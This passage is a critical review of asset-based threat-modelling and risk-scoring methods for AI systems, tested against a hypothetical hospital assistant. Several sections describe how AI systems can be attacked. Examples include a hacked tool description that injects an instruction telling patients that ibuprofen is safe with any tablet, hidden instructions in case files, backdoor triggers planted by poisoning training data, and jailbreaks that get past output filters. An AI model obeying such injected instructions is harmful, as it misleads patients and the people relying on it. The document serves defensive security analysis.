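Additive weighting also assumes that the criteria are independent, but controls often depend on one another. Forensic investigators need logs, so even an excellent forensics process is of little use in an organisation that doesn't log anyone's actions, but the formula would still give it a full score.

Breier had tried to deal with this problem seven years earlier, in *On Identifying Proper Security Mechanisms* (Breier and Hudec, 2013). Breier and Hudec rated eleven objectives from ISO/IEC 27002 by how well each protected against ten common types of breach, then looked for objectives whose ratings were correlated. The correlation between having a security policy and training staff, for example, was 0.79. Their formula raised an objective's score if a related objective was in good order. Security professionals still had to decide which objective depended on which,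 because a dependence could run in only one direction. Software updates help antivirus software to work, but antivirus software does not help updates. The 2020 framework has no such adjustment, which makes it much easier to use but means that it treats 31 interdependent controls as independent.

### Coverage is not risk

These formulas have no term for the chance of an attack. Early in the paper, Breier and colleagues list things an organisation should find out about an attacker, including motive, goal, skill and equipment. They also sort attacks into types, such as poisoning and tampering with stored models. This information can affect the result only through the experts' judgement when they set the weights.

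If the hospital received a credible warning that a criminal group had begun attacking medical chatbots, the likelihood of harm would rise, but every score would stay the same because neither the value of the patient records nor the condition of the controls would have changed. Likewise, a model on a public website and a model on a locked-down internal network would get equal scores if their asset values and controls matched. The framework measures how much of an organisation's value its controls cover, which is useful to know but is not risk in ISO's sense.

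Leaving likelihood out can be justified because few organisations have enough records of attacks on their models to estimate how often one will succeed, and an invented probability can make a score look more scientific than it is. Breier and colleagues also want a method that helps against attacks nobody expects, whose frequency can't be estimated. But the omission is a problem when money is short, because a hospital then needs to know which of its poorly protected assets are likely to be attacked. Later methods try to fill this gap, including *FRAME* (2025), which rates how feasible each attack would be.

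The scores can still help an assessor decide where to look. Multiplying an asset's value by the gap between its protection score and the maximum gives a rough measure of uncovered value. For proactive availability in the example, this is about 57 points for asset 4, 25 each for assets 1 and 3, and 1 for asset 2. The assessor could then ask about likely attackers for asset 4 first and leave asset 2 for later.

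A further weakness is that each asset has only one value, which applies to all three security properties. A leak of the hospital's archive of old replies would be a scandal, but hardly anyone would notice if the archive went offline for an afternoon. A single rating would therefore overstate the importance of availability or understate that of confidentiality. Rating each property separately would fix this and add only two judgements per asset.

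### Improving the score by deleting a control

Because the relative weights for each asset add up to 1, removing a control spreads its weight across the remaining controls. This is reasonable when the control does not apply, since an organisation would otherwise lose marks for failing to label data that needs no labels. But an organisation can also raise its score by removing a control it has implemented badly.

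In the example, load balancing is the weak point, with an implementation score of 0.2. If the assessor removes it from the list, storage becomes the only control for proactive availability and takes all the weight on all four assets. Total coverage then rises from 0.34 to 0.90 without any change to the system itself.

Requiring assessors to document removals and give valid reasons offers some protection against this, but only if somebody reads the reasons. An assessor can also get much of the same effect in the fourth step, where the paper requires no such record. Changing load balancing's contribution to asset 4 from 4 to 0 raises coverage to 0.64. An assessor could make this change innocently, believing that load balancing has little to do with that asset.

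The same arithmetic inflates the scores of assets with few controls. Asset 2 scores 0.90 for proactive availability because storage is its only relevant control and is in good order. Yet the experts gave storage a base weight of 1 out of 5 for this purpose, and its contribution to asset 2 is 2 out of 5. Neither number affects the score, because a lone control gets a relative weight of 1.00 however weak it is. A hospital using the method should therefore report the raw products (B × M) alongside the scores, and have someone other than the assessor approve any removal or any contribution of zero.

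### What the cost curve decides

Breier and colleagues add a cost formula to help organisations decide how far to take each control. If Y is the cost of bringing a control to implementation score S, and Ymax is the cost of implementing it fully, then:

Y = ((2S − 1)³ + 1) × Ymax ÷ 2

The cost curve rises steeply at first, flattens in the middle and steepens again towards the end. Getting a control to 0.1 costs 24% of the full price, as does going from 0.9 to 1, while going from 0.4 to 0.6 costs less than 1%. The paper gives no cost data to support this curve, and the nearly free middle is harder to believe than the high cost of starting and perfecting a project.

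The assessor finds the most efficient plan by choosing the implementation scores that minimise the total cost of the controls divided by the total coverage they provide. Breier and colleagues suggest adding up all six kinds of coverage if an organisation wants balanced security. The assessor can try every combination with three controls, but 31 controls produce far too many, so Breier and colleagues recommend using optimisation software.

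In their example, Breier and colleagues require every control to score at least 0.1 and report best scores of 0.8 for load balancing, 0.7 for storage and 0.7 for robust training. Trying all the combinations in steps of 0.1, with the corrected weights and all six kinds of coverage, gives the same scores. The plan would cost about 31,500 of a possible 57,000 units and provide 73% of the attainable coverage.

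This looks like a finding about the three controls, but it owes much more to the curve. For a single control, coverage is simply S multiplied by a constant that depends on the weights and asset values. Expanding the cost formula and dividing it by S shows that cost per unit of coverage is proportional to:

4S² − 6S + 3

This expression is smallest at S = 0.75. The constant changes the ratio's value but not where its minimum falls, so the formula would give 0.75 as the best score for a lock on the server room, a training course for nurses or any other single control, whatever it protected. With several controls, the best scores can differ from 0.75, but in the example they stay close to it, at about 0.76, 0.75 and 0.74 when calculated in finer steps.

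The best plan depends heavily on the shape of the cost curve. If storage, the most expensive control, cost 60,000 instead of 30,000, its recommended score would not change, and the best plan in steps of 0.1 would be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. But if the curve were replaced by a straight line, so that half the protection cost half the price, the best plan would change completely, to full load balancing with the other two controls at the minimum of 0.1.

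That minimum also matters, because without it the ratio is lowest when the organisation spends money only on load balancing, raising its score to about 0.75. Load balancing offers slightly more coverage per unit of cost than the other controls, but this plan would leave confidentiality and integrity unprotected. The same problem affects such ratios in general, because adding other controls to the best-value one can never improve the ratio. The hospital would do better to fix its budget, set minimum scores for the controls it cannot do without, and look for the plan with the most coverage. It would also need real quotations from suppliers in place of the curve.

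Even then, the calculation could not show whether the spending was worthwhile. The model values assets in points on a scale, not in money, so nobody can compare the price of a control with the loss it would prevent, as methods that estimate losses in money try to do. The model also leaves out fines, which is a large omission for a hospital full of medical records. Breier and colleagues note that violations of the EU's data protection law can cost an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, and tell readers to consider such costs separately.

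### Evidence and later work

Breier and colleagues tested the method only on the example they constructed. They report no trial in a working organisation, so there is no evidence on whether two assessors would give the same system similar scores, or whether organisations with high scores suffer fewer incidents. It would be fairly easy to test the first by having several security teams score the same system. If their scores differed widely, that alone would be a reason not to base a budget on them.

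Breier and Hudec quoted a similar doubt from a 2009 survey by Verendel, who argued that researchers could rarely validate numerical security scores against real data. They hoped to prove Verendel wrong by building a method from small parts that people could check one at a time. Their method already left out likelihood. They adapted a scheme that used attack frequencies to set priorities, but weighted controls by how well they met a standard's objectives. The 2020 paper uses the same additive structure but does not report the separate checks.

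Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, kept the framework's classification of attacks by the attacker's knowledge, goal, timing and precision, but did not use its scoring of controls. They carried out a poisoning attack on a small neural network that recognises German road signs and measured the damage and the effort. Poisoning half of the training images reduced the network's accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps, about 17 minutes of computing and roughly 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

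This comes closer to measuring risk, since easier attacks are presumably more likely. But Schröder and Breier could not combine steps, seconds and memory into a single effort score, and they advise readers to interpret each separately. They had no comparable data from other attacks or from networks with defences, so they could not say whether 21 steps is a lot. Their reported damage score of 4.62 is also puzzling, because the four measures they print add up to 3.89 by the method they describe. And an attacker who can alter half of a training set has already bypassed most of the data controls on the 2020 list, so the experiment measures the worst case.

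Other researchers have kept the asset-based approach and put more work into testing it with users. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), a University of Zürich team asked participants to use its tool, ThreatFinderAI, to recreate a threat model that security experts had made for a healthcare platform.

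## ENISA's asset list and the ThreatFinderAI tool

The Zürich team took its list of assets from *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published in December 2020. ENISA defines assets much as ISO does, but for AI it also counts anything crucial to the job the system is meant to do.

### Seventy-two assets in six categories

ENISA divides the life of an AI system into twelve stages, which run from setting a business goal through training and deployment to checking whether the system was worth building. It then lists the assets that matter at each stage. The full list has 72 entries:

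| Category | Entries | Examples | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | Raw data, labelled data, training data, validation data | Archive of old replies |
| Models | 11 | Training algorithms, model parameters, trained models | Trained model and its weights |
| Actors | 8 | Data scientists, data brokers, cloud providers, end users | Engineers, nurses, supplier of the original model |
| Processes | 13 | Data collection, labelling, tuning, maintenance | Selecting and cleaning old replies |
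| Environment and tools | 16 | Cloud, processors, software libraries, database systems | Rented servers, records database |
| Artefacts | 14 | Access control lists, data indexes, model architecture | Search index, rules on who may open a record |

Treating people and suppliers as assets is sensible. The hospital does not own its cloud provider, but patients will get no replies if the provider fails.

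Many entries in ENISA's list overlap. "Model", "trained models", "tuned model", "model parameters" and "training parameters" are separate entries, and the hospital's weights could go under any of them, so two assessors could easily produce different lists for the same system. Unlike ANSSI, ENISA doesn't separate business assets from supporting ones. It classes "value proposition and business model" as an artefact, alongside access control lists. Intel's method uses only eight types of asset.

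The more serious gap for the hospital is that ENISA's list has no entry for prompts or outputs. It omits the patient's message, the fixed instructions and the draft reply, even though the draft is the most likely to hurt somebody. The entry for data indexes does fit the assistant's record search well. ENISA warns that an attacker can time searches before and after adding an item, and infer whether other items exist that the attacker is not allowed to open. At a hospital, that could reveal who is a patient.

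### How threats attach to assets

ENISA's threat modelling has five steps: choose the security properties the system should have, map the system, identify the critical assets, identify threats to them, and look for vulnerabilities. ENISA's report mostly stops after the fourth step, because vulnerabilities depend on the particular system.

ENISA sorts threats under eight headings: deliberate abuse, eavesdropping and hijacking, physical attacks, unintentional damage, failures, outages, disasters and legal problems. It therefore counts accidents as threats, whereas ANSSI's definition excludes them. For each threat, ENISA describes what could happen and names the security properties and asset categories at risk. For example, a flood of traffic that overwhelms a service threatens the availability of assets in the "environment and tools" category. A backdoor in a model from an outside supplier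 threatens all three security properties of assets in the "processes" category.

ENISA lists 72 assets but links each threat to one or more of the six asset categories, not to individual assets. A processor and a chart-drawing program are both in the tools category, so a team that looks up threats by category gets the same threats for both.

Some of the entries are also odd. "Data poisoning" is attached to processes, tools and models but not to data, so a team looking up threats to its data would have to find poisoning under other names, such as "backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets". Membership inference comes under "elevation of privilege", which security staff normally use for gaining access rights one should not have. Label manipulation appears three times with largely the same description. ENISA links it to integrity and availability when it is deliberate, to availability alone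 when it is accidental, and to confidentiality and integrity when it is a malfunction, although it is hard to see how a wrong label would leak information.

ENISA counts 74 threats, but its table has 96 rows because of such repeats.

The report covers ten further properties, including safety, robustness and explainability, and derives the risk to them from the risk to the basic three. For example, a loss of integrity or availability may reduce safety. But transparency, explainability and the protection of personal data may suffer when any of the three is lost, so nearly every threat endangers them and the mapping does little to help a team set priorities. ENISA does not rate likelihood or severity, and it leaves controls to a future "AI toolbox".

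### A shorter list in five layers

In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) arrange assets by their place in a computer system. An IT department could probably list most of these assets from records it already keeps.

| Layer | Assets | Typical weak points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Passwords and keys, datasets, models, source code, libraries | Poisoning, evasion, model theft |
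| Software | Online model services, applications, virtual machines | Bugs, exposed passwords, bad security settings |
| Storage | Databases, files, cloud storage | Weak authentication, poor backups |
| System | Servers, racks, data centres | Outdated firmware |
| Network | Firewalls, routers, load balancers | Bad configuration |

Tidjon and Khomh call all the weak points vulnerabilities, although those in the data layer are attacks. They also define an asset as something the organisation owns, which leaves out staff, suppliers and, on a strict reading, the hospital's rented servers. But their list includes passwords and encryption keys, which ENISA's omits.

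They add a simple notation that would improve any asset list. A function takes an asset and a person or program, and returns the person's or program's level of access to the asset: none, read or write. If the function returns "write" for John and the training file, John can change or delete it. Filling in these levels for the hospital would show how many people can alter the archive of old replies.

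The study draws on 89 attack scenarios (though the counts for its three sources add up to 88) and 854 software repositories for machine learning. The most common flaws in the repositories let an attacker crash a service or write past the end of a program's memory. Both are old problems in ordinary software, which is a good reason to keep servers and libraries on the asset list along with the models.

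*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) repeats the five layers almost unchanged. Its evidence is newer and comprises 93 threats: 26 from MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI), 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from academic papers. Software agents built on a ChatGPT model extracted attack techniques, vulnerabilities and life-cycle stages from more than 300 articles.

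The threats now include prompt injection and attacks on retrieval-augmented systems like the hospital's, but the asset list still has no category for prompts or retrieved documents. The results also need checking. For example, the paper describes GPT-2, a language model, as a convolutional neural network, which is a different design used mostly for images.

### What ENISA has published since

In 2021, ENISA followed its 2020 threat report with *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*. According to a summary in ComplexDiscovery's *Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI?*, ENISA later acknowledged that the two reports do not cover the whole AI life cycle or the infrastructure around it. This is surprising because the asset list has twelve life-cycle stages, but ENISA did acknowledge in the 2020 report that it treated threats to cloud services and networks only briefly.

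Organisations were still waiting for practical help in June 2025. That month, ENISA's advisory group urged the agency to produce a guide to securing AI systems, a risk-management toolbox and a simple worksheet for small firms (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*). The group's opinions do not bind the agency.

ENISA has since shifted its attention to attackers who use AI. In July 2026, it published a note on the most advanced models, which can find software flaws and combine them into working attacks (ENISA, 2026). One company told the agency that it had catalogued about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026. With the newest AI tools, it was finding about 500 a day. ENISA (2026) published its yearly threat report in September, and in November Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks,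 says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) covered the agency's latest findings on AI in attack and defence.

The July note leaves the 2020 asset list unchanged, but it makes asset lists in general more useful. A team cannot fix 500 flaws a day, so it has to know which ones affect valuable assets. The note quotes advice from Ireland's national cybersecurity centre to review asset inventories now. It also warns that attackers can chain flaws that look harmless separately, so a team cannot ignore every flaw in a minor asset.

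### From a diagram to a control

ThreatFinderAI puts ENISA's list inside a drawing program. The user draws the system with 72 symbols, one for each asset, and the software looks up threats to whatever is in the drawing. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* sets out seven steps:

1. Choose an objective, consisting of a key asset and the security property that matters most for it.
2. Draw the system, including stages that a supplier handles, such as collecting the original training data.
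3. Let the tool extract the assets. Each symbol carries hidden labels, such as its category, which the software can read.
4. Let the tool find threats by matching those labels against a catalogue. The user can choose ENISA's threats, MITRE ATLAS or the AI Exchange of OWASP, a software security foundation.
5. Go through the suggestions and keep the relevant ones. The tool highlights threats to the key asset and can filter the rest.
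6. Look up controls, which the tool selects by the type of asset and the life-cycle stage of the threat.
7. Estimate what the remaining risks could cost the business.

The team tried all seven steps with a law firm. The firm's legal advisers often need objection letters, which an assistant produces from a template and the customer's details. The firm wanted to know whether a large language model could write them. The firm chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as its key property. It was less worried about errors, because advisers would check every letter, and about outages, because staff could still write letters by hand.

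A cloud specialist drew the design and chose the OWASP catalogue, having come across other OWASP projects. The tool extracted ten assets from the drawing, four of them relevant to confidentiality: customer information, case files, the prompt and the output. It suggested six threats to customer information. The specialist filtered out those that arise during model development, since the firm would not train on customer data. Three threats remained: customer data leaking through the prompt, sensitive material appearing in the output, and theft from the customer database. The firm already faced the risk of theft, so the analysis continued with the other two.

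For leaks through the prompt, the tool suggested removing or disguising personal details, restricting access and encrypting the connection. For sensitive output, it suggested filtering, monitoring and having a person review each letter. The firm considered all these measures feasible.

This was quick and sensible, but it probably missed prompt injection, which is not among the three threats. The specialist passed over the case files because they came from an outside service and were not critical to the firm, but that is what makes them useful to an attacker. The model has to read them, so hidden instructions in a case file could lead it to put the wrong customer's details in a letter. The hospital could make the same mistake with referral letters if it ranked documents only by their value and didn't consider who could write or change them.

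### Estimating the loss

The firm identified two remaining risks. It could be fined and lose customers if the software failed to disguise personal details, and it could face a legal dispute if a letter contained copyrighted text from the case files. For each kind of loss, experts estimated a best and worst case for the cost of one event and for the number of events in ten years, and said how confident they were in these ranges.

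Take the fine. The experts expected between zero and two fines in ten years, each costing between 10,000 and 100,000 Swiss francs, with 90% confidence. The tool represents the cost of one event with a log-normal distribution, in which most losses are moderate and a few are very large. The paper does not explain how the tool fits the curve, but a standard way is to treat the range as the middle 90% of losses:

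median loss = √(lowest × highest) = √(10,000 × 100,000) ≈ 31,600

One fine in twenty would then cost more than 100,000 francs, and these large fines pull the average up to about 40,400.

The tool models the number of events with a Poisson distribution, which needs only an average. An average of 1.1 fines in ten years fits the experts' range, because it gives a 90% chance of two or fewer fines. There is a 33% chance of no fine, a 37% chance of one, a 20% chance of two, and a 10% chance of three or more.

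The tool then runs 100,000 simulations. One run might draw two fines, of 22,000 and 61,000 francs, for a total of 83,000, while another might draw none, for a total of zero. The tool reports an optimistic total, which a fifth of the runs stay below; an "expected" total in the middle; and a pessimistic total, which four-fifths stay below. With the assumptions above, these are 0, about 28,000 and about 80,000 francs.

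The published results are much higher:

| Loss | Events in ten years | Francs per event | Optimistic | Expected | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

The expected total for fines is about five times the one calculated here. A different way of fitting the curves might explain part of the gap, but the results also fail a simpler check. Multiplying the highest number of events by the highest cost gives 200,000 francs for fines, 2.5 million for lost customers and 300,000 for the dispute. All three pessimistic totals are higher than these figures, so the tool's results imply a more than one-in-five chance that losses exceed each worst case. The paper also calls the results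 annualised, although the experts estimated events over ten years.

The tool probably simulated more events than the experts had in mind. Lost customers would be by far the largest item either way, so the firm could still rely on the order of the three risks, but it should not rely on the amounts. A firm that treated the figure of 1.8 million francs as accurate might drop the project. The team concluded that the assistant could pose a strategic risk unless the firm decided how much risk it would accept, and suggested letting customers choose between a semi-automated service and a more expensive one done entirely by experts.

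The team acknowledges that nobody can prove such estimates correct, because data on AI risks is scarce. A firm can still compare losses given in francs with the price of a control, which it cannot do with Breier and colleagues' points.

### Seven people and a healthcare platform

For the user study, four experts first made a threat model of a platform being developed for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Two specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They compiled 44 threats by hand from industry reports and academic papers, without using ThreatFinderAI.

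Seven people then watched a video tutorial, learned about the platform and modelled its threats with the tool. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. Two had master's degrees in data science and practical experience with AI, three had bachelor's degrees in software or information systems, one was a pharmacist and one had studied law. The experts who had made the original model assessed the results.

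Four of the seven participants found all the relevant threats: both data scientists, one of the software graduates and the pharmacist, who had struggled to identify assets. The paper does not report how many threats the other three missed, and its claim that "participants effectively identified all potential threats" overstates the result.

Participants also rated the tool on a standard ten-question usability scale, scored out of 100. The average was 62, with scores from 45 (the law graduate) to 85 (a software graduate). The paper calls this acceptable, but it is below the score of about 68 that researchers usually treat as average for the scale. One of the data scientists disliked the diagram editor.

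The result on threats is encouraging for a hospital with no security specialists, but the task was easier than it sounds. The tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found, so participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them, and anyone who selected the whole catalogue would have found all 44. The paper notes that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but does not report how many they wrongly kept. The catalogue also very likely counts some threats two or three times, since 96 is exactly the number of rows in ENISA's table.

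There was also no control group. Seven similar people might have done just as well with a printout of ENISA's table, so the results may be due to the list rather than the software.

Comparing participants with an expert baseline tests whether beginners with a tool reach the same answers as specialists, which is useful to know when specialists are scarce. The team accepts that this does not establish whether the specialists were right. A participant who overlooked the same threat as the experts would still get full marks. This baseline also could not reveal gaps in the catalogue, because everything the experts found was already in it. A harder test would count how many weaknesses each group found in a system where the researchers had planted them, including some that no catalogue covers.

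## Intel's method: eight asset types and what an attacker could do to each

In 2025, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid published a method that uses eight asset types, far fewer than ENISA's 72 entries. The assessor records what an attacker could do to each asset, then compares the record with a library of attacks. ThreatFinderAI suggests a threat whenever the matching symbol appears in the drawing, but Intel's method also checks whether an attacker would have enough access to carry out the attack.

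### Eight types of asset

| Asset type | What it covers | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Prompts, added context, descriptions of tools and results from them | Patient's message, fixed instructions, retrieved records |
| Outputs | Generated text, error messages, requests to use a tool | Draft reply |
| Output details | Sources used, confidence scores | List of records behind a draft |
| Datasets | Processed raw data, other datasets | Archive of old replies, patient records |
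| Model parameters | Weights, their updates, and the numbers a model computes while it runs | Trained model |
| Validation criteria | Rules and thresholds for testing and monitoring | Standard a retrained model must meet before launch |
| Validation results | Accuracy figures, statistics, recommended actions | Test scores, alerts |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the model's design, the learning rate and the rules for selecting data | Settings for training on the archive |

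Intel's list includes prompts and drafts, which ENISA's omits. The two validation types are also useful, because an attacker who can loosen the standard a retrained model must meet no longer has to hide the damage to the model.

The eight asset types don't include servers, passwords, staff or patients' safety. The Intel researchers expect a team to cover the first three in its ordinary security work and to ask what a break-in there would allow someone to do to the eight types. A hardware specialist, for example, might report that a certain fault lets an attacker briefly alter the model's weights while it runs. The specialist doesn't need to know which attacks on AI would follow, because the library supplies them.

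### Nine capabilities

The Intel researchers divide confidentiality and integrity into four attacker capabilities each, but keep availability as a single category. The division distinguishes, for example, someone who reads one patient's record from someone who copies the whole database, though both have broken confidentiality.

| Property | Capability | What the attacker can do | At the hospital |
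|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Inspect | Read the whole asset | Copy the archive |
| Confidentiality | Partially inspect | Read some of it | Open one patient's record |
| Confidentiality | Indirectly inspect | Learn about it from its effects, such as response times | Work out from drafts what the archive contained |
| Confidentiality | Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | Count the messages that reach the model each night |
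| Integrity | Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it, without constraints | Replace the weights |
| Integrity | Make limited changes | Change some of it, or make only changes that nobody will notice | Alter a few doses in old replies |
| Integrity | Influence | Affect it through a related asset | Steer a draft by editing a record |
| Integrity | Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it | Send a message that becomes part of the prompt |
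| Availability | Withhold | Keep others from using it | Crash the records search |

"Contribute" is the most useful of the nine capabilities. Tidjon and Khomh's notation gives each person no access, read access or write access, so it has no good entry for a patient or a referral-letter writer who cannot open the prompt but whose words go into it. The Intel researchers consider "contribute" especially common and damaging in AI, since it is enough for prompt injection and some kinds of poisoning.

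The method assumes that a strong capability includes weaker ones, so an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also read it, add to it and delete it. This is deliberately cautious. Some systems let people write to a file they cannot read, and a team that knows its system works this way can rule out the extra capability. For each attack, the library lists only the minimum capabilities an attacker needs, so that teams do not overlook attackers with little access.

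### From one asset to the next

Most assets have parts, and power over one part gives an attacker weaker power over the whole. Suppose a training set combines two sources. An attacker can change one source, but only subtly enough to get past the people who label the data, and has no access to the other. These limited changes still enter the combined dataset and may be enough to poison it.

The paper's examples of this rule are slightly inconsistent. An attacker who can arbitrarily change some of the raw data can make limited changes to the dataset, but one who can arbitrarily change a tool's description can only contribute to the prompt. The difference matters because the method assumes that someone who can make limited changes to an asset can also read part of it. A team unsure which capability applies should record the stronger one.

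When one asset derives from another, power over one also gives an attacker indirect power over the other. A model's outputs depend on its inputs and weights, and the weights depend on the training data. An attacker who has never seen the training data can therefore learn about it by studying the model's answers. Similarly, an attacker who can send any query and read every answer can learn about the weights, which is how model extraction begins.

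Both rules apply in a single chain of events if the hospital connects its assistant to an outside service that checks for drug interactions, and somebody then breaks into the supplier's website. Software pastes the supplier's description of the service into each prompt so that the model can determine when to use it.

1. The attacker can make arbitrary changes to the description, and adds an instruction to tell patients that ibuprofen is safe with any tablet.
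2. The description is one part of the model's input. The attacker cannot see the patient's message, and so can only contribute to the input as a whole.
3. The draft depends on the input, so the attacker can influence the output.

The attacker's control weakens along the chain, but the possible harm grows. A false product description can harm someone only if it changes the advice in a draft. If the hospital adds sent replies to its archive and retrains on them, the chain gets longer, and the attacker can contribute to the dataset and influence the next model's weights.

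Exposure also varies with the life-cycle stage. Training software has to read the dataset but does not need to change it, so the hospital can give it read-only access. Someone who hijacks the training software could still corrupt that training run, but not the stored dataset. The paper's summary table lists datasets as absent once a model is in use. This is not true for the hospital, because its assistant searches patient records all day.

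### Matching attacks to access

The analysis has five steps:

1. Specialists break each known attack into requirements. Each requirement names an asset and the minimum capability an attacker needs over it.
2. The team goes through the life-cycle stages it controls, lists the assets at each, and records the capabilities that known vulnerabilities could give an attacker.
3. For anything that comes from outside, such as a pre-trained model, the team records what an attacker might already have done to it. It justifies these assumptions with evidence such as the supplier's reputation, records of the model's origin, or the amount of outside research on it.
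4. Software compares the attacks with the capabilities from the second and third steps, which together make up the "adversary footprint".
5. The team chooses controls.

The rule in the fourth step is simple:

an attack is in scope if, for every requirement, the footprint contains a capability over the same asset that is at least as strong

If any requirement isn't met, the software marks the attack out of scope and records the reason. The team could use that record to explain to a manager why it ignored an attack that was in the news.

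The paper's main example is a backdoor, a form of poisoning in which the model misbehaves only when an input contains a certain trigger. The attacker wants to get an offensive advert past a filter and needs two capabilities to do so. The first is contributing to the training data, so that the filter learns to associate the trigger with harmless adverts. The second is making limited changes to the offensive advert, so that it contains the trigger. The attack fails if either is missing, for instance if the attacker poisons the data but cannot afford the advertising space. At the hospital, any registered patient can put a trigger phrase in a message, so the team should concentrate on who can add text to the archive.

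A control does not have to remove the original weakness. For example, if a model might contain a backdoor, a team could check its outputs against a second model or a non-AI source instead of retraining it.

The published algorithm could mislead a team because it looks for each requirement anywhere in the footprint, without checking that a single attacker has all the capabilities. If a dishonest contractor can add to the archive and a stranger can send messages, the algorithm will report a possible backdoor even if the two aren't working together. The Intel researchers do tell teams to separate attackers by level of access, and the simplest way is to keep a footprint for each and run the comparison on each one.

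### A document-retrieval system

The Intel researchers applied the method to Enterprise RAG, a design for company assistants that resembles the hospital's. Software extracts text from documents, emails and chats and stores it in a vector database, which represents passages as lists of numbers so that a program can search them by meaning. Filters check the request before the software builds the prompt, and they check the answer afterwards.

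They listed seven key assets: the company's documents, the model that turns text into numbers, the vector database, the language model, its fine-tuning data, users' queries and the answers. They then identified three possible weaknesses. An attacker who got past the login might manipulate requests, weak filters might let prompt injection through, and poor access controls might expose the database.

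For a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to ignore its limits, an attacker would have to write specially worded queries, get past the filter and receive the unfiltered answer. The researchers concluded that the documents and the vector database had strong protection, but that a sophisticated prompt might defeat the filter. They recommended concentrating on that weakness. They also assigned controls to each part of the system:

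| Part of the system | What an attacker might do | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Company data | Steal or poison documents | Access controls, data validation, integrity checks |
| Data processing | Steal the embedding model, corrupt the database or add fake entries | Validation of stored entries, detection of unusual data |
| Language model | Extract the prompt, jailbreak the model | Input cleaning, output filtering, limits on context |
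| Monitoring | Read or alter logs | Logs that nobody can change, real-time monitoring |

This is weak evidence for the method. Any specialist would have suspected the filter without a formal analysis, and the case study does not report an attempt to defeat the filter. The researchers had built software to do the matching but do not say how many attacks it ruled in or out here. They also abandon much of their own vocabulary. The paper's table describes attackers' powers mostly as "read", "write" and "execute", and the filter, where they found the main weakness, is not one of the eight asset types.

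Their other example, an assistant that writes and compiles computer code, is more convincing. An attacker publishes a malicious software package under the same name as one of the company's private packages, then gets the assistant to add that name to a project without specifying where to find the package. The build software downloads the attacker's version. The attack depends on access to project files, the ability to start a build and knowledge of the private package names, so a team that examined only the language model would miss most of it. One recommended control forces every build to use the private source, which would work even if the attacker fooled the model.

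### One analysis or one for every attack

The Intel researchers' main argument for starting from assets is that it saves work. A team that starts from a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS has to work out how each step of each attack would apply to its product, and re-examine the product whenever a new attack appears. With Intel's method, the team analyses the product once. When a new attack appears, a specialist breaks it into requirements, and every team with a footprint can then check by computer whether the attack applies to its product.

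Catalogues are growing. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project, and ATLAS now has monthly releases. A hospital group with ten AI systems would need 450 checks to test 45 techniques against each system. If it had an up-to-date footprint for each system, it would need only 45 breakdowns, one per technique, and perhaps none if somebody else published them.

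The saving is plausible, but the Intel researchers did not measure it, and they were still building their library when they wrote. The hospital would also have to revise its footprint whenever the supplier replaced the model or an engineer connected a new tool, and AI products may change as quickly as the attacks on them.

The method also does not do away with attack catalogues, because its library is one. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks and for gaps in its coverage of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. ATLAS has since added material on agents, but Intel's library would also be limited to known attacks, since nobody can break down an attack that nobody has thought of. The footprint is still useful against unknown attacks, because a team that sees that any stranger can contribute to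 the prompt has reason to worry even before anyone has identified a specific attack.

### The case against starting from assets

Critics reply that a list of assets does not show how an attack unfolds. Microsoft's 2015 blog post *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* describes a company with one very valuable machine and a shared server that hundreds of employees use. An attacker who takes over the shared server can steal passwords as people log in. Two of those passwords open two office computers, where the attacker finds the passwords of two administrators of the valuable machine. A defender who ranked the machines by value would have protected the valuable machine and neglected the rest.

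Intel's method partly answers this objection because its rules about parts and derived assets turn the list into a graph. But the graph links only data, models and outputs, and leaves out shared passwords and logins. The hospital would therefore learn that an attacker could get from a receptionist's computer to the patient records only if its ordinary security work had already found the connection. The matching rule also does not account for the order of events. It can show that an attacker has everything needed for a backdoor, but not whether poisoned text would reach the archive before the next training run.

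Adam Shostack, who wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling*, objects to starting from assets. In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, Shostack (2014) quotes the book's statement that there is "no direct line from assets to threats" and writes that a team with a finished list of assets still needs another method for finding threats. His example is a bank whose main asset is money. Nearly every system at the bank can reach the central ledger, including some, such as tax calculators, that one might expect only to read it. Listing all the places with access to the money produces a model of the bank's software, but takes extra time in meetings with people who understand the business, so Shostack thinks the team should have started with the software.

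The Shostack + Friends blog adds that defenders list the things they value, which may not be what attackers want. After Russian hackers broke into US government networks through SolarWinds software, a news report speculated about nuclear secrets and vaccine data as possible targets. *The Asset Trap* guesses that the hackers were really after the keys that servers use to sign official emails, because a thief could use them to forge messages that pass every check. Few organisations would have put those keys on an asset list. *Assets, Again* attributes some of the trouble to the word "asset" itself, which people use for things they want to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones to either.

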